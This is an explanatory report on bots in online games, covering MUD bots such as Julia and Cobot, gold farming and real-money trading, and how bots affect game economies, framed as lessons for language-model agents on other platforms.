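# What bots in multiplayer online games show about AI agents in human communities

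## How bots and money work in an online game

In a massively multiplayer online game, or MMO, thousands of players share one lasting world that runs on a company's servers. The world carries on when a player logs off, and characters keep what they own between sessions. The best-known example is *World of Warcraft*, which had ten million subscribers when Judge Callahan described it in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a United States appeals court ruling about a bot. A game bot is a program that plays a character in place of a person. The operator is the company or person that runs a game's servers and sets its rules. Blizzard Entertainment is the operator of *World of Warcraft*.

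Bots and people have shared online games for more than thirty years, and operators have tried to deal with the bots through bans, lawsuits, detection software, legal markets and redesign. Programs built on large language models can now act for long periods in other places that people made for each other, such as online shops, forums and archives. Which lessons from the games apply to these programs, and what rules should the platforms adopt?

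### Servers, clients and programs that play

An MMO runs on two pieces of software, a client and a server. The player installs the client, which draws the world on the screen and turns key presses and mouse clicks into commands. The server keeps track of the world, including where each character stands, what it owns and whether an attack has hit. Little data passes between the client and the server. For *Identifying MMORPG Bots* (2009), Chen, Jiang and colleagues recorded about 200 hours of play in *Ragnarok Online*, a Korean MMO. The human players' clients sent roughly one packet of data a second, each carrying a command such as an attack or a step, and the server sent back one to five with updates on the character and its surroundings.

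The server receives each player's actions as a stream of commands, and no single command shows who or what produced it. The game designer Raph Koster wrote in *The Laws of Online World Design*, a list of maxims from people who built early online worlds, that "the client is in the hands of the enemy." A careful operator therefore has the server check each command against the rules, so that a player with a modified client cannot falsely claim to have a million coins. A bot that sends only legal commands passes every such check, and Chen and colleagues noted that many bots do nothing a regular player could not do.

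A bot can replace the player, the client, or both. Glider, the bot in the *World of Warcraft* lawsuit, replaced the player but not the client. Its user described the character and set where and when to hunt. Glider then moved the mouse and pressed the keys while the user, its website said, could "eat dinner or go to a movie". Kore and DreamRO, the two *Ragnarok Online* bots that Chen and colleagues studied, also replaced the client and communicated directly with the server. Each went to an area full of monsters, killed the nearest one, took the loot and moved to the next until its backpack was full. It then walked to a market, sold everything and started again. Users could also type orders to either bot at any time, and when they played this way the bot replaced only the client.

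Substitute clients can be legitimate. Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022), in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, reported that about three quarters of the players of *Old School RuneScape*, a fantasy MMO, used an open-source client that the operator, Jagex, had approved. But anti-cheating software bundled with the official client cannot inspect a computer on which that client never runs. Hobbyists and researchers have gone further and replaced the server. They run their own copy of an online game, called a private server, outside the operator's control, and can admit whatever bots they like.

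Bots also differ in what chooses their next action, and this affects how they behave when something unexpected happens. Everyday usage blurs these differences, and Chen and colleagues use "scripts", "macros" and "bots" as names for the same thing. A macro plays back a fixed list of key presses or clicks that a person chose and recorded in advance, whatever is happening in the game. *The history of bots in games*, a page from Denuvo, which sells anti-cheating software, describes a programmable gaming mouse from 2009 that could fire a weapon many times with one click.

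A scripted bot reads the state of the game and applies rules that a programmer wrote. It may get that state from the colours on the screen, the computer's memory or the server's packets. One of Denuvo's examples is a fishing bot that clicks when the pixels around the float change colour. The bots Kore and DreamRO followed more complex rules, such as drinking a healing potion whenever health fell below a set level. Chen and colleagues found that these two bots sent commands either when a timer ran out or when a packet arrived.

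A learning bot acquires its rule through training on recorded or repeated play. Nobody writes the rule down, and the bot's maker may be unable to state it. Denuvo places the rise of such bots in the 2010s and shows that by 2021 to 2023 many sellers advertised machine learning as a standard feature, though advertisements are weak evidence of what the products did. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, remembers results and pursues a goal over many steps. Its user can state the goal in ordinary words. It can also hold a conversation, which makes it harder for operators to detect, because their staff have long identified bots by trying to chat with them. Some bots may combine these methods, with a language model deciding where to go and a script controlling the walking.

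### From a sword to gold to dollars

Most MMOs have a currency of their own, usually some kind of gold. A faucet is a game rule that creates currency, as when a slain monster drops coins. A sink is a rule that destroys it, such as a repair fee. Koster calls the second a drain, and so did Lance Stites of the publisher NCsoft, who explained the economy of the MMO *Aion* to Game Developer, a trade publication, as a bathtub: gold keeps pouring in, and without a drain "the inflation would be extreme". If *M* is the gold in the game at the start of a week, *F* what the faucets create during it and *S* what the sinks destroy, then

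*M* next week = *M* + *F* − *S*.

Trade between players does not appear in the sum, because it only moves gold from one player to another. Bots affect the sum through *F*. If a faucet pays gold for each kill, a bot that hunts around the clock earns twelve times as much as a person who hunts at the same speed for two hours a day. If the designer sized the sinks for the person, prices may rise.

An operator can measure these flows from its own logs, and the operator of *EVE Online*, an MMO set in space, publishes them. The *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for March showed a 17% rise in the total flow from faucets, and the April report showed a return to about February's level. Anyone can download the raw data for both.

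Players trade because few gather or make everything they need. In *Old School RuneScape*, most trade goes through the Grand Exchange, a marketplace that matches offers to buy and sell much as a stock exchange does. Suppose a player wins a sword from a monster and lists it for 20 million gold, and a buyer bids 21 million. The exchange sells the buyer the sword for 20 million and refunds the extra million. Under the 2022 rules, the seller pays a 1% tax of 200,000 gold, leaving 19.8 million. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues valued a million gold at about $1.45 that year, so the seller's gold would be worth roughly $29.

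To get dollars, the seller has to find a customer on an outside website, take payment there, then meet the customer's character in the game and give it the gold for nothing in return. Selling game currency, items or accounts for ordinary money is called real-money trading. The seller may not get the full $29, because the $1.45 figure comes from the bond, an item that Jagex sells for real money. Players can resell a bond for gold, and the buyer can exchange it for membership of the game, but bonds offer no way to turn gold back into dollars. *World of Warcraft* also had no approved way to sell items for money, as *Going Out of Business* (2016), a study of auction houses in online games, observed, and outside firms filled the gap.

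In the last step, the server logs a gift but no payment. *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023) stresses how hard it is to match transactions inside a game with payments outside it. It also describes a variant in which a player builds up a valuable account and sells it on a site such as eBay.

Gold farming is gathering currency or items in bulk, by hand or by bot, to sell for real money. Some farmers are lone players with a spare computer. Others work in groups that *Show Me Your Account* (2019), a paper on detecting bots from their finances, compares to companies. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues counted items worth 4.5 trillion gold traded on the Grand Exchange on an average day, or about $6.5 million at the exchange rate they used, and their data missed a quarter of the players. Most of that was surely ordinary trade, but the total is large enough that even a tiny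 share makes farming worthwhile.

### Spoiling the game, and starting again under a new name

Griefers play to spoil the game for others, while gold farmers annoy other players as a side effect of emptying a hunting ground. Griefing rarely requires breaching the game's code. Koster's list of what players will do to one another, whatever the game's design, includes blocking doorways, stealing kills and pestering. Bots can be used for griefing as well as for farming.

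Both problems get worse when accounts cost so little that one party can hold many and replace any that the operator closes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains part of the reason with a simple model. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get 0. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If names are fixed and everyone's record is public, a mild rule keeps everyone honest. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and they punish anyone who broke it. This works as long as players stay for at least two rounds on average.

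If players can change names for free, a player can cheat, take 2 points, come back as a newcomer and do it again, so the rule fails. A convention that still works is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by putting up with bad treatment until they have a record worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious, or honest players make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. An entry fee would let a community trust its newcomers, but it would also shut out people who gain little from taking part.

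An MMO imposes dues on newcomers, because a new character is weak and poor and somebody has to spend weeks raising it. Glider was a program for playing those early levels, so a bot can reduce the work of establishing a new identity. Operators also have trouble identifying the players they ban. Koster warned designers that they would never have a "solid unique identity" for their problem players, since even addresses and credit cards can be fake.

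Suppose a replacement account costs a farmer *c* to buy and raise, earns *g* a day and lasts *T* days before the operator closes it. Farming is profitable as long as *gT* is greater than *c*, and an operator can try to change any of the three. In a ban wave, the operator closes many detected accounts at once after a delay. This deliberately lengthens *T* so that bot makers cannot easily tell what gave them away. Faster and harsher bans shorten *T* but increase the risk of false positives, which are customers wrongly classed as bots.

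### When a lesson from a game carries over

Social scientists saw early that MMOs might serve as laboratories. In *Virtual Worlds as Petri Dishes for the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Castronova and Falk (2008) pointed out that a large game runs on many servers, each starting as an identical copy of the same world with different people in it. If one rule is changed on one server, the others become the control group. They had tried a small version themselves with Arden, a world that students built in almost two years on a $250,000 grant. People there bought less of a thing when it cost more, as the law of demand predicts. Part of the appeal for Castronova and Falk was that the subjects would be real humans instead of simulated ones. In commercial games some of the subjects were bots, which complicates research on humans but makes the games useful for this report. Bots and people met there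 in large numbers, under rules that the operator could change on a known date, and the server could log what followed.

Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues studied one such change, the 1% tax that Jagex introduced in December 2021. The tax in gold rose in steps with an item's price, so they could compare trade on either side of a step, a cleaner test than most government taxes allow. They found no meaningful difference in trade volume.

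In *Virtual Worlds Don't Exist*, the sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta objected to treating games as miniature societies, showing that players' social ties extend well beyond the server. Alliances in *EVE Online* recruit by time zone and fight propaganda wars on forums and YouTube, and some Chinese guilds, with up to 100,000 members, span several games and may have business interests in gold farming. This is a good reason to distrust conclusions about a society drawn only from server logs. The objection matters less for the study of bots, because gold farmers' customers and income were outside the game from the start. Ducheneaut (2010), in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories*, took a middle view. Assuming a direct match between games and more familiar settings may be too optimistic in some cases, though perhaps less so than one would first think, and researchers can ask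 where and why the match fails.

A lesson about bots in an online game carries over to another platform if three things are similar there: what people gain from running bots, how hard or expensive it is to get a new account, and what powers the operator has.

Payoffs determine who runs bots and who is harmed by them. A farmer makes money from hours of repetitive play. A rule that makes such play worthless would end the farmer's business, but it may have no effect on someone who runs a bot for attention or out of spite.

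When an account is closed, its owner loses the money paid for it, the weeks spent on a character, and the character's gold and good name. A ban that ends a gold farmer's business in a game where a character takes a month to raise could therefore matter little on a site that asks only for an email address.

The operator of an MMO has unusual powers. Blizzard's terms forbade bots and the sale of accounts, and they let the company alter the game client on a player's computer without asking and end the player's right to play. Characters existed only on Blizzard's servers, so a player whose account was closed lost everything in it. An operator can also change the game's economy overnight, by cutting off a source of new money or taxing trades. When a countermeasure worked in a game, it matters which of these powers it relied on, because a shop, a forum or an archive may have only some of them.

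## Bots in text worlds, 1989 to 2001

Bots first lived among players in MUDs (multi-user dungeons), online worlds that consisted entirely of text. The server printed a description of a room and of everyone in it, and players typed commands to walk, talk, fight or pick things up. A MOO ("MUD, object-oriented") was a MUD with a programming language in which users could make their own rooms and objects. These worlds had far fewer people than a large MMO. LambdaMOO, a popular one, had several hundred regulars, and a MUD's administrators, often called wizards, could deal with troublesome players and programs one at a time.

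A bot in a MUD only has to read and send lines of text. People there also appear only as text, so the bot can look much like one of them.

### Julia

Michael Mauldin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started a family of MUD bots in November 1989. The best known, Julia, went online in January 1990. Mauldin told Time that he built it for TinyMUD, an early experiment in online community, to stage a Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Foner's *What's an Agent, Anyway?* (1993), a study of Julia and the people who met it, explained that the program ran outside the MUD and logged in over telnet, the plain text link that human players used.

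Once inside a MUD, Julia and related bots explored it by sending the MUD's own commands. Leonard (1996) described in the Wired article *Bots Are Hot!* how they moved through the growing world and noted who was in each room and what was happening there. Julia could then answer players' questions about the MUD's layout. It also passed notes, sang songs and played the card game Hearts, according to *Entertaining Agents*, a web page about the bot.

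These bots had less innocent uses too. One of them could log every conversation in a MUD, or close the accounts of players who broke a rule. It could also listen while two people talked and repeat the conversation to anyone who later asked what one of them had said. A player could do the same, but less reliably, because players get tired and forget things.

Julia's helpful answers sometimes revealed that it was a bot. In one competition it told a judge that it was one year and ten months old. Mauldin gave it a contest mode that turned off some of its quick factual answers, but in ordinary play he put being helpful ahead of seeming human. Julia also paused for a couple of seconds whenever it saved its map. In *A peek at Julia's implementation*, a chapter of his study, Foner wrote that it was probably reasonable for Julia to reveal such machine-like habits, since they might otherwise surprise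 players.

Mauldin published Julia's source code, and descendants of the bot appeared in other MUDs. Koepke (1999), writing to a mailing list for MUD developers, called the TinyMUDs "rife" with bots and thought they were probably the only one of the four families of MUD where bots had ever been much use. Bots did not spread easily to the other families because, as Leonard pointed out, the various kinds of MUD used different programming languages, and a bot written for one might not work in another. By contrast, anyone who wrote a bot for *World of Warcraft* could offer it to all the game's players.

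### The Barney bots of Pt. MOOt

In a MOO, users could also program bots as objects inside the world. Pt. MOOt was an experimental city that Allan Alford, a student at the University of Texas, ran as a MOO in the mid-1990s. Leonard reported that bots at one point made up more than half of its population. Some performed city services. Others propositioned citizens, or begged and refused to leave until someone gave them money.

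In 1994 the city had an outbreak of Barney bots, which appeared as men in purple dinosaur suits and wandered around singing "I Love You, You Love Me". Some human players hunted them, but the Barneys multiplied faster than the hunters could kill them. Alford, who held the rank of archwizard, finally had to intervene.

Hunting can fail against a bot that copies itself, because the bots may multiply faster than the hunters can kill them. If each Barney makes one copy an hour and the hunters can kill ten an hour in total, a group of nine Barneys will die out, but a group of eleven will grow, and will grow faster as it gets larger. The hunters therefore have to act while the bots are few, before most people have noticed a problem. An administrator can act later, by removing every copy at once or blocking the command that makes new ones.

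The share of bots in the city's population is less alarming than it sounds, because many of them were part of the simulation. A bot that works as a city clerk around the clock need not bother anybody. The Barneys were a nuisance because there was no limit on their number and they sang to people who had not asked to hear them.

### Scripts that hunted and healed

Koepke's remark about the TinyMUDs holds only for bots that were characters in their own right. In MUDs where people fought monsters, players automated their own characters. Koster, who had designed rooms as a builder on LegendMUD, described how this came about in *A brief history of botting* (2008).

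The first MUD players used plain telnet, which has no separate line for typing, so incoming text ran into whatever the player was typing. Programmers soon wrote clients, such as TinTin and TinyFugue, that added an input line, drew maps and ran triggers. A trigger is a rule that sends a command to the server whenever certain text arrives.

One common use of triggers was "autohunt". Many characters had a skill called "hunt", which told the player in which direction a monster might be. The player was supposed to walk one room that way and hunt again. With a trigger that sent the next move automatically based on the direction given, the player typed "autohunt fisherman" once and arrived at the fisherman after a few screenfuls of text. Another trigger cast a healing spell when a message showed that a companion was hurt. A third made a character get up as soon as an enemy knocked it down. Triggers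 removed the need to read and type quickly, which mattered a great deal in a fight.

Players could make a bot by combining enough triggers. When Koster first met Rick Delashmit, who became lead programmer of the early MMO *Ultima Online*, Delashmit was playing three characters at once, two of them by script. One, named Mirror, did to other players whatever they did to it.

The MUD where they met prohibited this, but few MUDs prohibited the clients themselves. Plain telnet was so frustrating that everyone told newcomers to get a client, then explained at length what that MUD allowed them to do with it. Administrators therefore had to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of a program that nearly everybody ran.

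They objected to triggers mainly because automated players could exhaust the supply of monsters. Designers had set the number of monsters and the pace of advancement for people who played at human speed. If an area produces 60 monsters an hour and ten players each kill five an hour, there are always some left. If three of those players switch to scripts and kill 15 an hour each, the group can kill 80, and the area runs out. The other seven then find less to do and fall behind, even though they play the same way as before. Koster recalled that the pressure on everyone to automate could become intense, because nobody likes to be worse at something than everyone else.

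LegendMUD permitted autohunt scripts, but its builders put "deathtrap" rooms along the routes the scripts commonly took. A character who walked into one could lose all its equipment. Attentive players could go around these rooms, but players who relied too much on the script tended to forget that some routes led through them.

The traps had some advantages over a ban. Builders did not need to identify script users, so they could not wrongly accuse anyone, although a careless human could still walk into a trap. Players could still use autohunt where it was merely convenient, but the traps made it risky to stop watching the game, and being able to do that is most of the appeal of a bot. But a player who knew where a trap was could write an exception into the script, so the method depended on builders who knew the common routes and were willing to keep changing the map. Koster gave no figures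 for how much autohunting declined.

### Cobot in the Living Room

The best-documented bot of the period was Cobot, built by researchers at the telephone company AT&T. It operated in LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis had founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. LambdaMOO took the form of a mansion, and its users had built most of what was in it. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues reported on Cobot's first months in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2000) and published a longer account under the same title in 2006.

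Before releasing Cobot, Charles Isbell spent several months as an ordinary user, making friends, learning the etiquette and asking people what they thought of the idea. Cobot was then stationed in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Its makers compared it at first to a new piece of furniture, and it could answer only one or two questions about why it was there.

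Cobot also counted what people did. Every action in LambdaMOO, including speech, was a "verb", such as say, hug, wave or zap. Cobot recorded how often each person used each verb and how often others used it on them. It kept similar counts for each verb and each pair of people. Over about a year it logged 2.9 million events, or one every 10 to 11 seconds.

After a month, Cobot's makers let people ask about these counts. Users could find out whom they interacted with most, who behaved like them, or how they stood with a particular person. To compare two people, Cobot treated their verb counts as two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculated

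similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. A person with 3 hugs and 4 waves scores 1 against a person with 6 hugs and 8 waves, because the proportions are the same, and 0.6 against a person who only hugs. Since everybody talks, the score could be misleadingly high. Isbell's own character and one friend were 95.9% similar across all verbs, but only 58.3% when Cobot left out the common verbs for speech.

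Before the change, people had directed about 3 of every 1,000 events in the room at Cobot. Immediately afterwards, they directed more than 50 at it, over twice as many as at the next most popular resident. At the room's usual pace, this was a rise from about two dozen events a day to about 400. Isbell's character also became more popular, because people wanted him to explain the bot.

People also began to treat each other differently. They discussed their rankings, and some competed to move up Cobot's list of favourite playmates or to become the "most hugged". One user told another, with a show of tears, that they could not play together so much now that Cobot had shown the affection to be one-sided. One man looked for company by asking Cobot who was like him and starting a conversation if that person was in the room. Isbell and colleagues had not expected such large effects, and some were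 so severe that they had to add controls.

Cobot's developers also gave it more to say. It had been choosing from prepared replies, which regulars soon recognised. Now it searched a few long documents for a sentence that shared words with what someone had just said to it. The first document was the manifesto of the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and users were soon asking Cobot whether it was a communist. Much of what it said made no sense, but people seemed to remember the replies that did.

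*Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a later phase in which users could train the bot through reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns to favor those that earn rewards. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as keeping quiet, raising a topic, commenting on the mood of the room or introducing two people it had never seen interact. Anyone could reward or punish it with a command, or more weakly with a hug or a spank.

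Over five months Cobot took 63,123 such actions, and 254 people gave feedback on 3,171 of them. Of those people, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one person responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received feedback. The researchers had expected feedback to be uneven, so they had Cobot learn each person's tastes separately and combine those of whoever was present. The person who responded most loved "roll calls", a word game in which people chime in to agree with a slogan. Cobot started many more of them when this person was in the room and returned to a more even mix afterwards.

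The average reward fell over the five months, even though Cobot was getting better at matching the tastes of its keenest trainers. Isbell and colleagues suggested that people got bored with what they had once liked, and that satisfied people stopped rewarding Cobot. A community that relies on such feedback may therefore have trouble telling whether people are content or indifferent.

Some residents complained that Cobot made the Living Room noisier, and people did have a new reason to perform in front of the bot. Some users with female characters said it had drawn more young men there. Attention to Cobot jumped so soon after the new feature appeared that the feature almost certainly caused the increase. The evidence that Cobot changed the room in these other ways is weaker, because there was no similar room without a bot to compare it with.

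### The privacy dispute

Residents asked early on what Cobot was recording, some jokingly and some seriously. Most residents kept their real names from casual acquaintances. Residents of LambdaMOO also argued about researchers in general. Some disliked being watched and quoted, so they wanted to regulate or ban researchers.

Cobot's makers responded by limiting what it collected and whom it told. It counted only what happened in its presence, and it did not repeat anyone's words. People could generally ask only about themselves, and Cobot whispered the answer, so nobody else in the room saw it unless the person asking wanted them to. These limits ruled out the kind of gossip Julia's family could spread, but they left some gaps, since anyone could still ask which users were most "spammy" and get a list of names.

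Other controls dealt with noise. Any user could stop Cobot from speaking aloud for a random length of time, though it could still whisper. A group of trusted regulars could order it to ignore a particular person, because some users pestered the room by repeatedly asking it questions out loud. Isbell and colleagues thought it debatable whether the bot or the user was to blame. They called these measures the minimum necessary and said in 2000 that they were still revising them.

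By the time of the 2006 account, residents could also opt out by typing a command. This removed them from Cobot's statistical models, though Cobot would still reply if they spoke to it. The compromise let the researchers keep Cobot in the room, and it favoured them because Cobot counted everyone who didn't opt out.

### Small worlds and large ones

LambdaMOO could reach this settlement because it had only one Cobot, whose makers were there to hear complaints. They also wanted residents to accept the bot, so annoying people would have defeated their purpose. With fifty such bots from fifty owners, a resident might have to opt out fifty times, and an owner who wanted only the data could ignore complaints. Relying on trusted regulars also suited a small community. Twenty people in a room know who the regulars are, but a game with millions of players would need a formal way to choose them.

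Koster wrote his history of bots in response to the lawsuit over Glider. He doubted that either law or design would make bots go away, because people automate tedious things in real life too. He saw the question as cultural and thought each world should be able to set its own boundaries. Those boundaries depended on what players had come to accept. He noted that many popular add-ons that *World of Warcraft* allowed would have counted as cheating even among keen users of TinTin.

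Several readers objected in the comments. One asked whether "the world" that would set these boundaries meant the designers or the players, and how many of the players. Another agreed that the question was cultural but pointed out that *World of Warcraft*, with some eight million players, had no single culture. MUD communities had been small enough to build one, and had worked at it. This reader compared a game-wide ban to the makers of Monopoly taking away the board because a family had its own rule about Free Parking. A third thought the alternative was to recruit players selectively and make them co-owners.

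The objection is a good one, but the comparison with Monopoly leaves out the shortage of monsters. A family's house rule does not affect the game next door, whereas players on the same server compete for the same things, so those who automate leave less for those who do not. Two customs about bots can hardly coexist in one hunting ground, but the operator of a large game could allow bots on some copies of its world and forbid them on others, as long as players could not move gold or items between them.

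## Farming for real money and its effect on game economies, from 1997

MUD players were already paying each other for items and help with their characters in 1987, but the trade stayed small for another decade. In *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading*, Heeks (2010) traced the later industry to 1997. *Ultima Online* opened that year and brought thousands of players into one economy, and the auction site eBay gave sellers a cheap way to reach them. The Asian currency crisis also began that year. Governments responded by investing in broadband, some people who had lost their jobs opened computer cafés, and others spent their days playing games.

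### From spare-time sellers to gold farms

The first sellers were mostly American players who worked in their spare time, alone or with a friend or two. *Ultima Online*'s publisher welcomed the trade, according to Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist's *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (2011). They wrote it for infoDev, a World Bank programme that wanted to know whether such work could help poor countries.

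Traders first hired people to farm in *Lineage*, an MMO that the South Korean company NCsoft launched in 1998. They paid people around them to earn adena, the game's currency. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) cites reports that Korean cybercafés were turning into gold farms in 2001, and that Chinese workers were farming for Korean and Japanese players in the same year. By 2002, an American firm was hiring farmers in Mexico. When *Lineage II* reached American servers in 2003, the number of farms probably rose from dozens to thousands. *World of Warcraft*, which had more than 12 million accounts by 2010, then became their largest market.

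Most workers were men between 18 and 25. Many had moved to a city from the countryside, and others were students or unemployed locals. Relying on news reports, blogs and a little fieldwork, Heeks put typical pay in China at about $145 a month, usually with food and a dormitory bed. Reporters who visited farms described 12-hour shifts seven days a week. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist ran a survey, but only 26 people answered any of it. Of the 11 whose pay they listed, eight earned between $0.60 and $1.50 an hour, below Beijing's part-time minimum wage, then $1.70. The workers complained most about long hours and disapproving relatives, and much less about hostility from other players.

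Gold farmers sold to players who had more money than time. Surveys in Korea, China and the West found that 22% to 25% of players bought gold, items or similar services. Buyers tended to be older than other players. On two *EverQuest II* servers where the operator allowed the trade, the average buyer was 34 and the average player was 25.

### How the gold reached its buyer

A farm divided the work among its characters. Some killed monsters or mined ore, others stored and moved the gold, and another might deliver it, so the character a buyer met had often done no farming.

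Most farms could not sell directly to foreign customers, because they lacked the language skills and a way to take foreign payments. They sold through retailers, sometimes with a wholesaler in between. In the early 2000s the dominant retailer was IGE, an American company with a reported 60% of the market. Chinese retailers later took over much of the business, and by 2011 the eight largest each had yearly revenue above $10 million. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographies of gold farming*, an early summary of later fieldwork, placed production in China and customer support in the Philippines.

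Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist traced a hypothetical order for $100 of *World of Warcraft* gold, using figures from their survey and interviews. The buyer pays on the retailer's website, and PayPal takes $2. The retailer checks for fraud, finds it has no gold on the buyer's server, and posts an offer of $68 for the gold on a Chinese-language site that farms watch. A farm with ten workers accepts and sends the gold to the retailer's character, which forwards it to the buyer by in-game mail. The retailer keeps $30. The worker who earned the gold gets about $23, and the farm has $45 left for its other costs and profit. The server logs both transfers as gifts, although their pattern can reveal a farm.

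An advertisement beside a search for "wow gold" could cost gold retailers $6 to $8 a click, so they often lost money on a first order and counted on the buyer to return. They also advertised in the game's chat, and some laid out dead characters on the ground to spell a web address. Buyers also took a risk, because they could hardly complain to the game's operator if gold arrived late or not at all. Heeks cited a review site that had rated more than 400 traders and found only five extremely reliable.

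### Why bots replaced hired players

Heeks reproduced one Beijing farm's monthly accounts from 2005 or 2006, which show how profitable the trade once was. Ten workers each made 200 gold in a 12-hour shift, or 60,000 gold a month between them. At $17 per 100 gold, this brought in $10,200. Wages, food, rent and other running costs came to $2,790, which left $7,410 for the farm and its partners abroad, before the cost of computers. The $17 price may be too high, as another source from 2005 gave $10, but that price would still have left $3,210.

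Anyone with a few computers could start a farm, and competition brought the price of gold down. By November 2009, buyers were paying about 84 cents per 100 gold. Blizzard had also added new ways to earn gold by then, so a player could fairly easily make 100 an hour, six times the Beijing workers' rate. If the farm's costs had stayed the same, it would have spent about 78 cents to produce 100 gold and received only 59 cents after a retailer took 30%.

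If the farm replaced its workers with bots that earned as much per hour but ran all day, its output would double. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist reported that a bot farm needed perhaps a tenth of the staff, mainly to watch the machines, so wages and food would fall from $1,565 a month to about $160. Producing 100 gold would then cost about 19 cents. Electricity and accounts lost to bans would add to this, but the cost could rise a lot and still be below 59 cents.

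One industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that bot farms produced 50% of the gold that retailers sold, manual farms produced 30%, and hackers stole the other 20% from players' accounts. Nobody could check this estimate, but industry reports from the same period also described most farms as rooms of computers with a few people in charge. People still did powerleveling, in which a customer hands over a character for a professional to strengthen, because bots could not yet do all of it.

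The thieves also helped the bot farms directly. After emptying an account, they could sell it to a farm for far less than a new one cost. The operator might close these accounts sooner, but a farmer could afford to lose them.

### How large was the trade?

The earliest estimates came from counting sales on auction sites. The economist Edward Castronova put the trade at $5 million in 2001 and over $100 million in 2004. IGE's president guessed $880 million that same year. In 2008, Heeks's best guess was $500 million, but he thought anything from $200 million to more than $1 billion was possible.

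Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist based their estimate on buyers instead. For each region, they multiplied the number of paying players by the share who bought and by the average buyer's yearly spending. This gave $3.0 billion for 2009, about a quarter of what the games themselves earned. However, their table contains a mistake, shown in the last column here.

| Region | Paying players | Share who bought | Spending per buyer | Total as printed | Total as multiplied |
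|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 7 million | 24% | $369 | $620 million | $620 million |
| Europe, North America and Japan | 30 million | 22% | $369 | $578 million | $2,435 million |
| China | 69 million | 25% | $87.50 | $1,510 million | $1,509 million |
| Other developing countries | 15 million | 24% | $87.50 | $315 million | $315 million |
| World | 121 million | | | $3,023 million | about $4,880 million |

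The printed figure for Europe, North America and Japan matches a calculation that uses $87.50, the spending figure for developing countries, instead of the $369 in the table. Using $369 raises the world total to about $4.9 billion. That may be too high, because the $369 comes from Korean data, and Castronova estimated from an older survey that Western buyers spent only about $45 a year. With $45, the total would be $2.7 billion. The trade was probably worth billions, but the often-quoted $3.0 billion is much less exact than it looks.

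The number of jobs is just as uncertain. Heeks estimated that there were 400,000 gold farmers worldwide in 2008, while Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist calculated about 100,000 for 2009 by dividing the industry's total wages by a typical Chinese farmer's pay. In their calculation, bot farms paid $25 million in wages out of $835 million in revenue, while manual farms paid $165 million out of $501 million. Both wage figures are based on assumed shares of revenue, but they show how little work the bots left for people.

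### New gold and the price level

Players complained that farmers caused inflation, made gathering worthless and took all the good hunting spots. These are different effects, and they can counteract each other.

Bots can cause inflation by adding to the gold in a game faster than the game removes it. For example, if 10,000 players each earn 100 gold an hour from monsters for two hours a day, they create 2 million gold a day. If repair fees and other sinks destroy 1.9 million, the gold in the game grows by 0.1 million a day. If 500 bots also earn at the same rate for 20 hours a day, they create another 1 million. Fewer than one character in twenty is then a bot, but bots make a third of the new gold. If the sinks still destroy 1.9 million, the gold in the game grows by 1.1 million a day, eleven times as much as before.

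What this does to prices depends on how much gold the game already holds and what people do with it. Economists often write

*P* = *M* × *V* ÷ *Q*,

where *P* is the price level, *M* the amount of money, *V* the number of times an average coin changes hands in a given period and *Q* the quantity of goods sold in that period. Suppose the game holds 100 million gold. After 30 days it would hold 103 million without the bots and 133 million with them. If *V* and *Q* stay the same, prices rise by 3% in one case and by 33% in the other.

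Prices rise much less if sinks grow with activity. Without bots, the sinks destroyed 95% of new gold. If bots pay for repairs and travel at the same rate as people, the sinks will destroy 2.85 million of the 3 million gold created each day. The gold supply then grows by 0.15 million a day, and prices rise by 4.5% in a month instead of 33%.

Real games probably fall somewhere between these cases. A farmer wants gold to sell, so a farmer's bot may avoid fees and pay less into the sinks than a person would. But the customer who buys the gold may then pay the game for repairs or an expensive mount, which removes the gold from the economy, or buy a sword from another player, which keeps it in circulation. Gold that a farm holds in stock doesn't affect prices until somebody spends it.

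Bans can also act as a sink, because the operator removes the gold on the banned account. According to Jagex figures reported by PC Gamer (2024), the company was banning about 67,000 *Old School RuneScape* accounts and removing around 900 billion gold each week in early 2024. This averages about 13 million gold per account, worth about $20 at the 2022 price of game currency. The weekly total is about 3% of the value that players traded in an average week in 2022. These figures do not show how much gold the bots created, because a ban cannot remove gold that the farmer has already sold.

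### Cheaper materials and crowded hunting grounds

Many bots gather items instead of coins. In *Old School RuneScape*, players cut logs while training one skill and sell them to players who need them to train another. The sale only moves gold between players, so a woodcutting bot adds logs to the game but no money. This raises *Q* in the formula, which pushes prices down.

When bots lower the price of materials, they harm players who gather them to sell. A player who cuts 200 logs an hour and sells them for 100 gold each makes 20,000 gold an hour, but only 10,000 if bots halve the price. Players who buy logs benefit from the lower price, which may be why complaints about cheap materials come mostly from sellers.

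This distinction can disappear when a shop run by the game buys an item at a fixed price. Players will not sell to each other for less than the shop pays, so once bots have pushed the price down to that level, they sell the surplus to the shop. The shop pays with new gold, so bots that gather materials also create currency.

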